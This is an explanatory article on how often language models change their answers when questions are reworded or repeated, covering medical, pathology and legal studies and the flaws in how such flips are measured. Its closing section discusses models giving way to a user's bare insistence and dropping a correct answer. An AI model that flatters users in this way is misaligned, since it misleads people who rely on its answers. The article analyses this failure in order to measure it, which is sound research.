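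The model's label changed on 89 questions in all, though, and only 44 of these changes were to or from a right answer. In the other 45, the model moved between answering wrongly and not attempting the question. This happened even more on SimpleQA, where the same model got about 1% of questions right but its label changed on 22%, nearly all because of a change in its willingness to guess. A wrong answer and an admission of ignorance are very different for a user, but a label change on these two benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean that the model gained or lost a right answer.

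MATH-500 has no such complication, since its answers are either right or wrong. The smallest Qwen 3 got 76 of 129 problems right in their original wording. Across the paraphrases, it got 18 of those wrong and 12 others right that it had previously missed, so its accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points while 23% of its results changed.

If models had memorised the public benchmarks and failed when the wording changed, paraphrasing should mostly cause losses. Changes in both directions are therefore also evidence against this explanation. Memorisation may still explain part of the pattern on GSM8K, where all 13 models averaged 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on the paraphrases. Faulty paraphrases are another possible explanation, because human annotators disagreed with the automatic meaning check on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they examined.

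### Best-case and strict accuracy

Faghih and colleagues also ask how much of a model's accuracy depends on the wording. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly in wording $j$, and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ questions,

$$A_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j s_{ij}, \qquad A_{\text{strict}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j s_{ij}$$

Best-case accuracy, $A_{\text{any}}$, is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one wording. Strict accuracy, $A_{\text{strict}}$, is the share it gets right in every wording. The difference, called the reliability gap, is the share it gets right in some wordings but not others.

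On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 had a best-case accuracy of 85.7% and a strict accuracy of 58.5%, a gap of 27.2 points. LLaMA-3 8B, a much weaker model, had 51.0% and 13.1%, a gap of 37.9 points. These figures divide the questions into three groups:

| Model on TruthfulQA | Accuracy on original wording | Right in every wording | Depends on wording | Wrong or not attempted in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
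| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 58.5% | 27.2% | 14.3% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 28.8% | 13.1% | 37.9% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2% | 44.1% | 31.4% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 69.8% | 17.8% | 12.4% |

GPT-4.1 would score 76.3% on an ordinary benchmark, but nearly a quarter of those correct answers become wrong in at least one other wording. For LLaMA-3 8B, more than half do. On almost three quarters of the questions, wording made no difference to whether GPT-4.1 was right. On the rest, it was right in about 56% of the wordings, a figure that follows from its average of 73.7% over the paraphrases.

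Letting Qwen 3 32B reason at length before answering cut the wording-dependent share from 31.4% to 17.8%. The two figures come from somewhat different sets of questions (388 without reasoning, 275 with it), so the true effect may be larger or smaller. Across the four benchmarks, larger versions of Qwen 3 were generally more consistent than smaller ones, and reasoning reduced inconsistency at every size but did not eliminate it.

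As an evaluator adds wordings, strict accuracy can only fall and best-case accuracy can only rise. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly would have a strict accuracy of 73% with three wordings and 39% with nine. A gap measured with nine wordings therefore isn't comparable with one measured with three. The strict figures for the mathematics benchmarks need extra caution because Faghih and colleagues report two different values for the same models. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, they give 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another.

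Some researchers interpret best-case accuracy as a sign of hidden knowledge. If a model names the right capital city in even one wording, it probably didn't guess, since there are thousands of cities to choose from. The argument is weaker for questions with only two or three plausible answers, because a model that guesses on nine wordings has a good chance of being right at least once.

They also tried to recover this hidden knowledge by telling models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models then got more questions right, but for several of them wrong answers rose much more. GPT-3.5 abstained far less often, so its right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%. That looks more like extra guessing than recovered knowledge. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers, which is better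 evidence of recovered knowledge.

### Medical questions

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions. Nine of the models had extra medical training and seven were general-purpose. Half of the 200 base questions came from MedQA, which is modeled on the US medical licensing exam, and half from DiagnosisQA, on which most of the models scored higher. Each question was reworded in up to ten ways, such as by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. After checks that included a clinician's review, 1,761 rewordings remained.

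The models chose from five options, and the order of the options never changed. Alkaeed and colleagues took whichever option letter the model rated most probable as its answer, so there was no random sampling. They measured instability in three ways:

- Variation sensitivity is the share of rewordings that change the model's answer. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.17.
- Confidence variation is the average change in the probability the model gives to its chosen option. It was between 0.04 and 0.09.
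- Worst-case instability is the share of questions on which the model is right in some wordings and wrong in others. It ranged from 15% to 37%.

Worst-case instability is the same quantity as the gap between best-case and strict accuracy, so the medical results are in line with the 27- and 38-point gaps that GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3 8B showed on TruthfulQA, although the questions and answer formats differ. They also show that the worst rewording can matter even when a typical one has little effect. For LLaMA 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA, only 7% of rewordings changed the answer, but for 20% of the questions at least one wording changed whether the answer was right.

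A low instability score can be misleading, because a model that gets a question wrong in every wording is perfectly stable on it. The smallest general model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, has the lowest worst-case instability on MedQA, 15%, but it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, when blind guessing would get 20%. Qwen 3 Biomedical has the highest instability, 37%, and is also the most accurate model on MedQA, at 72%. Its strict accuracy must therefore be between $72 - 37 = 35\%$ and $100 - 37 = 63\%$. Even 35% would beat Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose strict accuracy cannot exceed 29%.

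Reframing the question was among the kinds of rewording that changed answers most on both datasets. Translating clinical language into lay language also changed many answers, particularly on MedQA. Expanding abbreviations or switching to the passive voice generally had less effect, which fits Gu and Chen's finding that the passive voice hardly mattered in their logic test. A paraphrase test made up mostly of light grammatical edits would therefore make a medical model look more consistent than it would be with patients, who describe their symptoms in their own words.

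Alkaeed and colleagues tested whether medical training makes answers more stable by comparing seven medical models with general models of the same family and a similar size on both datasets. In 13 of the 14 comparisons, the difference in how often answers changed was not statistically significant. In the other, the medical version of Qwen 2.5 7B was less stable than the general one on MedQA, by about 5 percentage points ($p = 0.0235$). They did not adjust for the number of tests. With 14 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 51\%$, so that single result is weak evidence. With only about 100 questions per dataset, the study could also have missed moderate differences in either direction. A buyer therefore can't assume that a medical model will be more stable, but the results don't show that medical training makes no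 difference.

Some of the instability came from compressing the models. The main experiment used 4-bit versions to save memory. When Alkaeed and colleagues repeated it at full precision with eight of the larger models, the worst-case instability of LLaMA 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA fell from 20% to 12%. Most models changed less than that, and a few became slightly less stable. A hospital that tests the full model and then installs a compressed one may get a different flip rate from the one it measured.

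Average shifts in the models' confidence had little relation to how often their answers changed. Mistral 7B's reported confidence on MedQA was 91%, but its accuracy was 38%. These models answered in a single step, without writing out any reasoning, and the results with Qwen 3 suggest that reasoning would have made their answers more consistent.

### Pathology slides

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images of tissue slides. They tested SlideChat, which is built for pathology, and two general models that accept images, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, with a text-only Qwen3 for comparison. For each question, the researchers changed the wording but kept the slide and the correct answer the same.

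Paraphrasing changed the answer on 8% to 23% of items, depending on the system, but none of the four systems showed a detectable change in accuracy. If accuracy stayed the same, as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so at most half of the changes, or 4% to 11.5% of items, replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Some of the other changes may have been from one wrong answer to another. When a paraphrase also added a framing sentence or an instruction to adopt a persona, the share of changed answers reached 25%.

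SlideChat was the most stable system, but in a separate experiment it answered almost as many questions correctly without the slide (74.41%) as with it (74.82%). The language model it is built on got only 43.52% right without the slide, close to the 40.7% it would have scored by always picking the most common letter. SlideChat had apparently learned patterns in the questions and answers during training and barely used the tissue. A system that ignores the image will often give consistent answers about it, so its consistency is not evidence about the patient's tissue.

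### Legal questions

US judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how an ordinary speaker would understand its words. Kevin Newsom, a federal judge, asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered a trampoline he had installed. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how much such answers depend on the form of the question. They gave 14 open models and GPT-4 nine versions of each of 138 insurance scenarios.

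They found that slight changes of format could lead to "wildly different conclusions", and that the models' judgments correlated at best moderately with those of people who had answered similar questions. However, only some of the nine versions are ordinary paraphrases. One swaps "yes or no" for "no or yes", which should make no difference. Others ask whether the contractor is *not* covered, or whether the model disagrees with the statement that he is not covered. Errors on these versions may reflect trouble with double negatives, which is a real flaw, rather than a poor understanding of "landscaping". A test by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, which Purushothama and colleagues describe, is closer to pure rewording. He generated 2,000 paraphrases for each of five scenarios and found that several models were considerably sensitive to the wording.

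In court, a lawyer can also try 50 wordings in private and show the judge the one that favours her client, a risk that a medical test wouldn't reveal. If the model's answer depends on the wording, whoever chooses the wording has some control over the answer, so ordinary paraphrases become adversarial without anyone writing a trick question.

Two other legal studies measured how much answers vary when the same question is repeated without rewording. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 hard questions based on federal appeals that judges had decided two to one. They sent each question to three models 20 times with the temperature at zero, which should make the replies as repeatable as possible.

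| Model | Questions on which the 20 answers disagreed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that can't be set to a temperature of zero, gave inconsistent answers to 14 of 50 questions. A question counted as unstable if even one of 20 answers differed from the rest, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the answers to a disproportionate number of the unstable questions were nearly unanimous. If 19 out of 20 of a model's answers favour the same party, two clients who ask the same question will get different answers about $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$ of the time.

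A legal expert read pairs of opposing answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument, and the judges had differed in the same way, so these contradictions need not be legal errors.

This result makes the paraphrase studies harder to interpret. Faghih and colleagues attribute flips to wording because they used deterministic decoding, but one of their models, GPT-4o, gave Blair-Stanek and Van Durme different answers to identical text. Companies' servers can introduce small numerical differences that occasionally change the answer when the decision is close. The effect is probably much smaller for a short factual question than for a contested appeal that takes pages of reasoning. A control that repeats the original wording, like the one Fluri and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, would separate the effect of wording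 from this numerical variation.

Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *The Lawyer That Never Thinks*, put identical questions to six models over 30 days and collected 12 replies per question from each. The questions came from the US bar exam and from psychological tests of reasoning. In one bar question, the police ask a murder suspect's aunt where they could find firearms, and she fetches a pistol that turns out to be the murder weapon. GPT-4 first answered that the evidence was admissible because a private citizen had found it. On another attempt, it answered that the aunt had been acting as an agent of the police. Alsagheer and colleagues used the models' default settings, so random sampling could explain such changes, as could updates the companies made during the month.

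In the same work, Alsagheer and colleagues cite earlier findings that formatting changes can alter a model's assessment of financial risk. Their own tests did not cover finance, but they plan to add it.

### What instability means for one patient or client

An unstable model isn't necessarily more dangerous to a patient than a stable one with the same average accuracy. Suppose two assistants are each right 90% of the time, but one always fails on the same tenth of questions, however people word them, while the other fails on a tenth of the wordings of every question. A patient who asks a random question in a random wording has a 90% chance of a correct answer from either.

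The clinic can identify the questions that the first assistant gets wrong and send them to a nurse, after which the remaining answers are all correct. It can't do this with the second assistant, which could get any question wrong. But asking the second assistant again in different words would often expose a mistake, while the first would repeat it. Patients rarely ask twice, so this helps them only if the clinic's software rephrases the question and asks again.

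Patients don't pick their wordings at random either. Someone who has little medical vocabulary or is writing in a second language will tend to phrase every question in a similar way. If the model handles that phrasing badly, the same person will repeatedly get bad answers, and an average over all wordings won't show it. Faghih and colleagues raise this as a fairness problem. The concern is plausible because Alkaeed and colleagues found that answers are sensitive to lay language, although they measured how often the answers changed and not whether they got worse.

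A legal client can have reason to complain if a model's answer changes with the wording of the question, even when every answer is defensible. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme describe a Virginia judge, James Shull, whom the state's supreme court removed from the bench after he settled a hard child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Either parent might have had a reasonable claim, but both were entitled to a decision based on the facts of their case. A client could make a similar complaint if her prospects depended on whether her lawyer typed "is she liable" or "would a court hold her responsible."

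Zhang and colleagues say the instability they found rules out clinical use, where the same case must get the same diagnosis. That standard is reasonable for a system that diagnoses on its own, but harder to defend for one that gives a pathologist a second opinion. She might still benefit from a tool that is right more often than not if she knows how often rewording changes its answers.

### Which models the evidence covers

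| Study | Field | What changed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | Facts, mathematics | Wording | 13, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 up to 32B |
| Alkaeed and colleagues | Medicine | Wording | 16 open models of 1.5B to 8B |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pathology | Wording | SlideChat, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3, Qwen3 |
| Purushothama and colleagues | Insurance contracts | Form of the question, including negation | 14 open models and GPT-4 |
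| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | US federal appeals | Nothing | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5, o1 |
| Alsagheer and colleagues | Bar exam, reasoning | Nothing | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Mistral, Llama |

None of these studies tested a leading model of 2026. The medical models are small enough to run on a single computer, and the commercial models in the legal studies are several generations old. The trends within the Qwen 3 family suggest that current models change their answers less often, at least on questions with clear answers. With reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 32B solved all 141 of its MATH-500 problems in the original wording and averaged 97% on the paraphrases.

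Newer models still contradict themselves on harder tests, as GPT-5.4-mini did on Gu and Chen's logical rewrites, although double negatives are a tougher test than a change of tone. Answers to contested legal questions may stay unstable for longer than answers to factual ones, because a better model can't settle a close call that the law leaves open. For medicine, the most important missing figure is how often a current model changes its free-text advice when patients describe the same symptoms in their own words. Multiple-choice results from 8-billion-parameter models are a poor basis for estimating it.

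## How much of a measured contradiction comes from the test itself?

A flip rate counts how often recorded answers differ, but a difference does not always mean that rephrasing made the model contradict itself. The two wordings may differ in meaning, the model's answer may have varied by chance, or the scorer may have misread a reply. Faults in the test can also hide contradictions, for instance when two different wrong answers get the same label. In some studies, these faults are larger than the effect the evaluators set out to measure.

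### Do the wordings ask the same thing?

An evaluator who treats a user's stated role or urgency as mere pressure will record a contradiction even when the model is right to change its answer. For example, the usual maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult is four grams. If the user adds that she is a nurse on a children's ward, the right answer depends on the child's weight, and four grams could be dangerous. Similarly, a person with an ordinary headache can usually wait to see a doctor, but a *sudden* severe headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain and needs emergency care.

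Some claims of authority change the correct answer to a question, but others don't. For example, "I'm a doctor, so just confirm that these two drugs are safe together" has the same correct answer as the plain question. Somebody therefore has to check whether each rewording changes the correct answer.

Alkaeed and colleagues checked more thoroughly than most that their rewordings kept the original meaning. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to reword each of their 200 medical questions ten times without changing numbers, negations, doses or severity. Three entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another, then compared each of the 2,000 candidates with its original in both directions, because "the patient has a fever of 39 degrees" entails "the patient has a fever", but not the reverse. The 1,776 candidates that passed were those for which at least two of the three models put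 the probability of entailment at 0.85 or higher each way, with a low probability of contradiction.

Two language models then rejected 23 of these, and a clinician who could not see their decisions rejected 15. The clinician then reviewed the 23 again and reinstated eight, which left 1,761. So the clinician rejected fewer than 1% of the candidates that the entailment models had passed.

That is a good result, though it rests on the judgment of one clinician, who reviewed only the candidates that passed the entailment models and not the 224 that failed. If those models tended to reject the wordings furthest from textbook language, the remaining questions are easier than the ones patients type, and the study understates instability.

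Faghih and colleagues had five people judge about 1,250 pairs of questions. The judges agreed with the automatic check on 92.4% of pairs for GSM8K and on up to 98.0% for the other benchmarks. Even a small share of faulty paraphrases adds up when an evaluator scores whole sets. If 7.6% of paraphrases are faulty and the faults fall at random, a set of eight contains at least one with probability $1 - 0.924^8 \approx 47\%$. Many faulty paraphrases won't change the answer, but strict accuracy is especially sensitive to those that do because it depends on the worst wording in the set.

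A repeat of the GSM8K analysis used a stricter filter that kept a paraphrase only if both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 judged it equivalent. Agreement with the human annotators rose to about 97.7%. The table shows how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across the paraphrases.

| Model on GSM8K | Mismatch, original filter | Mismatch, stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
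| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.08% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 13.68% | 13.10% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 17.70% | 18.78% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the filter, which is true of the overall pattern and of the weak models. But the stricter filter removed half of the instability measured in GPT-4.1-mini. This difference comes from only about 13 questions out of nearly 1,000, but it suggests that faulty paraphrases account for a larger share of the measured instability as models improve, because better models have fewer real flips.

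### What searching for flips does to the wordings

Alkaeed and colleagues justify their filter with an older result on automatic rewordings, which they cite inconsistently. They write in one place that 10 to 15% of the rewordings failed to preserve meaning, and in another that 38% did. The original paper, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), gives 38% as the share that introduced grammatical errors. It reports preservation of meaning as average ratings.

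Morris and colleagues examined two programs that swap words for near-synonyms until a text classifier changes its label. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning, and set 4 as the threshold. The average ratings for the two programs were 3.28 and 2.70. In one film review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, and most human readers would probably do the same.

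They then tightened the similarity limits for one of the programs and added a grammar checker. The ratings rose to about 4, and the program's success rate on five datasets fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. The success rate had clearly depended on how much the program was allowed to change the meaning. But stricter limits also throw out some valid rewordings, so we can't conclude that all the lost successes were false. The classifiers are also much older than today's chat models.

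This problem is worse for adversarial rephrasing than for ordinary paraphrase, because a search for wordings that cause flips also finds the faulty ones. Suppose that 5% of candidate rewordings change the meaning and half of those flip the answer, while only 5% of the valid ones do. Among the candidates that flip the answer, the faulty share is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 34\%$$

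An evaluator who keeps only the successful attacks has turned a 5% fault rate into a 34% one.

The equivalence scores for CAI-Bench's adversarial rephrasings are still placeholders, although Joseph opens the *contradish* readme by claiming that equivalence is "audited per case". The equivalence of some cases is debatable. In the case about bypassing an AI's safety guidelines, the upset user's AI might be refusing something harmless, and then a good reply would help her with that request. The refund questions are equivalent only because the shop's limit is 30 days. Under a six-week limit, the second customer would qualify and the first would not.

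The clinical study's filter wouldn't solve this. "I'm really upset" does not follow from the plain question, so an emotional rephrasing would fail the entailment test even when the correct answer stays the same. Adversarial rephrasings nearly always add something, so the auditor has to judge whether the addition changes the correct answer. In medicine or law, that takes an expert, which cancels some of the effort the evaluator hoped to save by working without an answer key.

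### Subtracting the noise of identical repeats

A refund assistant that refuses a request with probability 0.9 will give different answers to two wordings of it 18% of the time by chance alone. To correct for this noise, the evaluator sends each wording more than once and measures how often replies to the same prompt disagree.

Let $p_a$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to the first wording, and $q_a$ the probability that it gives $a$ to the second. One reply to each wording will differ with probability $1 - \sum p_a q_a$. Two replies to the first wording differ with probability $1 - \sum p_a^2$, and two replies to the second with probability $1 - \sum q_a^2$. Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the flip rate leaves

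$$\left(1 - \sum_a p_a q_a\right) - \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \sum_a p_a^2\right) + \left(1 - \sum_a q_a^2\right)\right] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

The remainder is zero exactly when the wording makes no difference to the model's probabilities.

If the second customer's wording lowers the chance of a refusal from 0.9 to 0.6, the flip rate is $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. The repeat rates for the two wordings are 0.18 and 0.48, which average 0.33, so the remainder is 0.09. An evaluator who repeated only the first wording would subtract 0.18 and report 0.24, which is far too high.

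The remainder of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 shift in probability, so it doesn't mean that the wording matters to 9% of customers. Since the remainder for any one question is at most 1, its average over many questions is a lower bound on the share of questions for which wording matters at all. If the evaluator has several replies to each wording, reporting the shift itself is usually clearer.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests whether models attend first to a living being or to an object when both are at risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts, and 262 of the paraphrases passed the researchers' checks. The researchers collected four replies to each accepted paraphrase and compared how often the models put the living being first under each wording. They found no statistically reliable shift in the four models tested, but they don't claim that every possible rewording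 would give the same result.

Without a baseline, random variation between runs can look like a large effect. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested models that search a collection of documents before answering, and in some runs put a wrong guess into the conversation first. For one model, Qwen3.5, the paper compared the first 50 pages retrieved with and without the wrong guess. Of all the pages in either list, 63.87% appeared in only one. Two runs without any guess differed by almost as much, 63.77%, so the first figure is not evidence that the guess redirected the search.

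Compared with a plain rerun, the wrong guess still led the model to retrieve slightly more of the pages that contained the answer. This effect didn't show in the overall turnover because nearly all of that turnover was due to chance.

A baseline also has to match the measure it corrects. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, independently for each reply and whatever the wording. Over nine wordings, its answers will conflict at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^9 - 0.05^9 \approx 37\%$. An evaluator who reports the share of nine-wording sets with any conflict needs to compare it with nine repeats of a single wording, since a baseline of two repeats would have a disagreement rate of only 9.5%.

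The estimate of run-to-run noise should also come from the same items as the rephrasing test. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model labelled passages in UK police logs five times for evidence of problems such as mental ill health. The majority label was "none" for 13,104 of the 15,400 passages, and the five runs nearly always agreed on those. Where the majority label was "strong" evidence, only about half to two thirds of passages got the same label every time. An average over all the passages would suggest very little noise, even though the noise was concentrated in the passages an officer would most want to find.

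Another option is to compare borderline cases with clear ones. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tests whether models can tell which conditions a program could check and which need judgment. It wraps each condition in fixed, neutral phrases, so no paraphrasing model could alter the condition's meaning. Claude Opus changed its label on 33% of borderline conditions and 5% of clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44% and 7%. The wrapping and scoring were the same for both groups, so they can't easily explain the gap. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of wording from chance, though, because borderline labels may also vary more when the same prompt is repeated.

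### Errors in grading and extraction

An evaluator with thousands of replies needs software to find the answer in each one. If the software can read only one format and rephrasing the question changes how the model formats its reply, the score will change even when the answer stays the same.

In a trial with a small model, Pagadala and colleagues found that a parsing error had produced the entire measured effect of a wrong hint. The parser marked 154 of 400 replies correct when the conversation contained no hint and none of 400 when it contained a wrong one, an apparent loss of 38.5 percentage points. Every reply marked wrong contained the right answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had asked for. The parser treated the marker as part of the answer, and the hint made the model add it more often. After the team deleted the marker, all 800 replies were marked correct. In another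 test, the parser rejected "115 students" because the answer key contained only "115".

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the published sensitivity to wording comes from the test itself. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format, such as whether the options had letters or numbers, but not the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, when software compared the probabilities of the answer options. When a second language model judged the written replies instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

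Scoring answers doesn't always require a language model. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a rule-based scorer that recognises equivalent expressions, and it produced rankings about as stable as those from a language-model judge.

Hua and colleagues' human annotations are less reassuring. Annotators marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and 27% of the 300 questions were marked right under some templates and wrong under others. For GPQA Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions, the share was 48%. It would be fairer to say that templates barely affect *average* accuracy than that they barely affect correctness, which is how Hua and colleagues interpret these results. Bad scoring seems to explain most of the variation in average accuracy between templates, but not the changes in correctness on individual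 questions.

Alkaeed and colleagues also read answers from option probabilities, the method that did badly with Gemma-2. But they reworded only the question, so their results are probably much less affected.

Two more recent results show that answer format still affects grading. *The Format Tax* (2026) compares a rule-based scorer with a model judge on mathematics problems. The two agreed on 96.6% of free-form replies and less often on structured ones, mostly because the rule-based scorer failed to extract a correct answer. It also credited a reply that mentioned the correct answer, −2, in passing but gave 1 as its final answer. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics puzzles, a better parser raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 but didn't change the scores of models with tidy output. A comparison of two models can therefore depend on which one formats its answers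 as the parser expects.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count replies that contain no readable answer. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) includes 717 Spanish claims that the researchers had changed from true to false. The base model gave a readable verdict on only 175 of them. Its accuracy was 73.7% on those, but 18.0% if the unreadable replies count as errors. In a paraphrase test, dropping such replies can hide instability on the hardest questions, while counting "unreadable" as a separate answer can create flips. The evaluator should report the results both ways, or keep unreadable replies rare. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), only 0.3% of replies were unrecoverable, and the researchers still checked each model whose answers seemed to have become more varied.

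Model judges also make mistakes. If a judge mismarks a random 3% of replies, it will give different marks to two identical answers with probability $2 \times 0.03 \times 0.97 \approx 5.8\%$, even if the model under test never contradicts itself. The flip rate on identical repeats includes this random error, so subtracting that rate removes it. Subtraction doesn't remove errors that one wording triggers and another doesn't, as with the source marker. Someone has to read a sample of the flips to find those.

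The choice of judge can also affect the measured spread. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini graded its answers and 0.020 when it graded its own. Faghih and colleagues reduced their dependence on any one judge by using four and requiring at least three to agree, though all four were also among the models they tested.

### What counts as the same answer

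Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 10 mg and a model answers four wordings of the question with 20, 40, 20 and 15 mg. If the evaluator records only whether each answer is correct, the model counts as perfectly consistent, because all four answers are wrong. If the evaluator compares the doses, five of the six pairs disagree.

Faghih and colleagues' main results use labels of this kind. Identical answers should always get the same label, but different answers may also share a label, so the number of label changes is a lower bound on the number of answer changes. The bound is weakest for inaccurate models, which have more opportunities to switch between wrong answers without changing the label. For mathematics, they also compared the numerical answers directly and found variation, even in the stronger models, that the labels did not show.

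Alkaeed and colleagues' measures differ in the same way. Their variation sensitivity counts a switch from one wrong option to another as a change, but their worst-case instability does not. Variation sensitivity is often closer to what matters for a patient, because two wrong diagnoses can lead to very different treatments.

How much a model appears to contradict itself depends partly on how its answers are compared. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) had a model rate job tasks by how exposed they are to automation, then reworded the instructions three times. The model's verdict of "exposed" or "not exposed" changed from the original for 11% to 16% of tasks, but only 2% to 4% of tasks moved more than one step on the finer scale of exposure levels. Both figures are correct, but the first is more relevant to someone who needs a yes-or-no decision.

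Agreement can also be high because a model rarely uses more than one label. A model that assigns "needs judgment" at random 95% of the time will give matching labels on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of pairs. In *Not Self-Decidable*, GPT-4o looked nearly stable under ordinary paraphrase for this reason, but was the least stable model when the researchers used fixed phrases instead.

### A worked correction

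Suppose an evaluator puts 1,000 pairs of wordings to two models, and has already fixed any extraction errors. Model A's answers flip on 180 pairs and Model B's on 140. Experts find that 80 of the pairs are not equivalent, and each model flipped on 40 of those. The evaluator removes them and then subtracts the repeat rate, measured on both wordings of the remaining 920 pairs. If $d$ is the raw flip rate, $u$ the share of non-equivalent pairs, $d_u$ the flip rate on those pairs and $r$ the repeat rate, the corrected rate is

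$$\frac{d - u\,d_u}{1 - u} - r$$

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flip rate | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| After removing non-equivalent pairs | 15.2% | 10.9% |
| Flip rate of identical repeats | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Remainder due to wording | 9.2% | 9.9% |

After both corrections, the two models are about equally sensitive to wording, given that the remainders have margins of error of two to three points from sampling alone. B looks clearly more consistent on the raw figures mostly because A's answers flipped more often by chance.

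Whether to subtract the noise depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The minimum error rate should come from the second row of the table, because at least one of two contradictory answers is wrong even if the contradiction arose by chance. Halving the figures in that row gives error rates of at least 7.6% for A and 5.4% for B. A clinic that wants to know how often two patients with the same question will get different answers should also use the second row, since random differences affect patients too.

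## Should a model hold its answer when a user pushes back?

Users who push back are sometimes right, so changing an answer after pushback, unlike changing it between paraphrases, is not automatically a fault. To count the change as a fault, an evaluator has to show that the user's objection didn't justify it.

### How far an objection should move an answer

Bayes' rule gives the standard. Write $R$ for "the answer is right", $W$ for "the answer is wrong" and $O$ for "the user objects". Then

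$$\frac{\Pr(R \mid O)}{\Pr(W \mid O)} = \frac{\Pr(R)}{\Pr(W)} \times \frac{\Pr(O \mid R)}{\Pr(O \mid W)}$$

The last fraction compares how often users object to right answers with how often they object to wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and users dispute 4 of the 80 right answers and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. When a user objects, the model is right only 4 times in 10, so it should switch its answer if the question is yes-or-no.

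When a question has four options, a model often shouldn't switch its answer because a user pushes back. If the original answer has a 40% chance of being right and the remaining 60% is divided evenly among the three alternatives, each alternative has a 20% chance, so the original is still the best guess. The model should check its answer and admit some doubt.

If users disputed right and wrong answers equally often, the fraction would be 1 and an objection would be no evidence that the answer was wrong. Repeating an objection adds very little evidence, because a user who is convinced he is right will keep objecting whether or not he is. His fifth "you're wrong" should therefore lower the model's confidence much less than his first.

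### Arguments, new information and bare insistence

Suppose a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, and the model correctly warns her that the combination can cause bleeding. She might reply in three ways:

- "I stopped taking warfarin last year." This is new information. The warning no longer applies, and a model that repeats it has made a mistake.
- "Ibuprofen is sold without a prescription, so it can't be dangerous." This is an argument. It contains no fact that the model lacked, so the model should judge the reasoning, which is bad.
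- "No, that's wrong." This is bare insistence. It is evidence only to the extent that users who say it tend to be right.

An argument is the hardest kind of pushback to score. A good one can justify changing the answer even if it adds no new facts, because models miss things that a perfect reasoner would already have considered.

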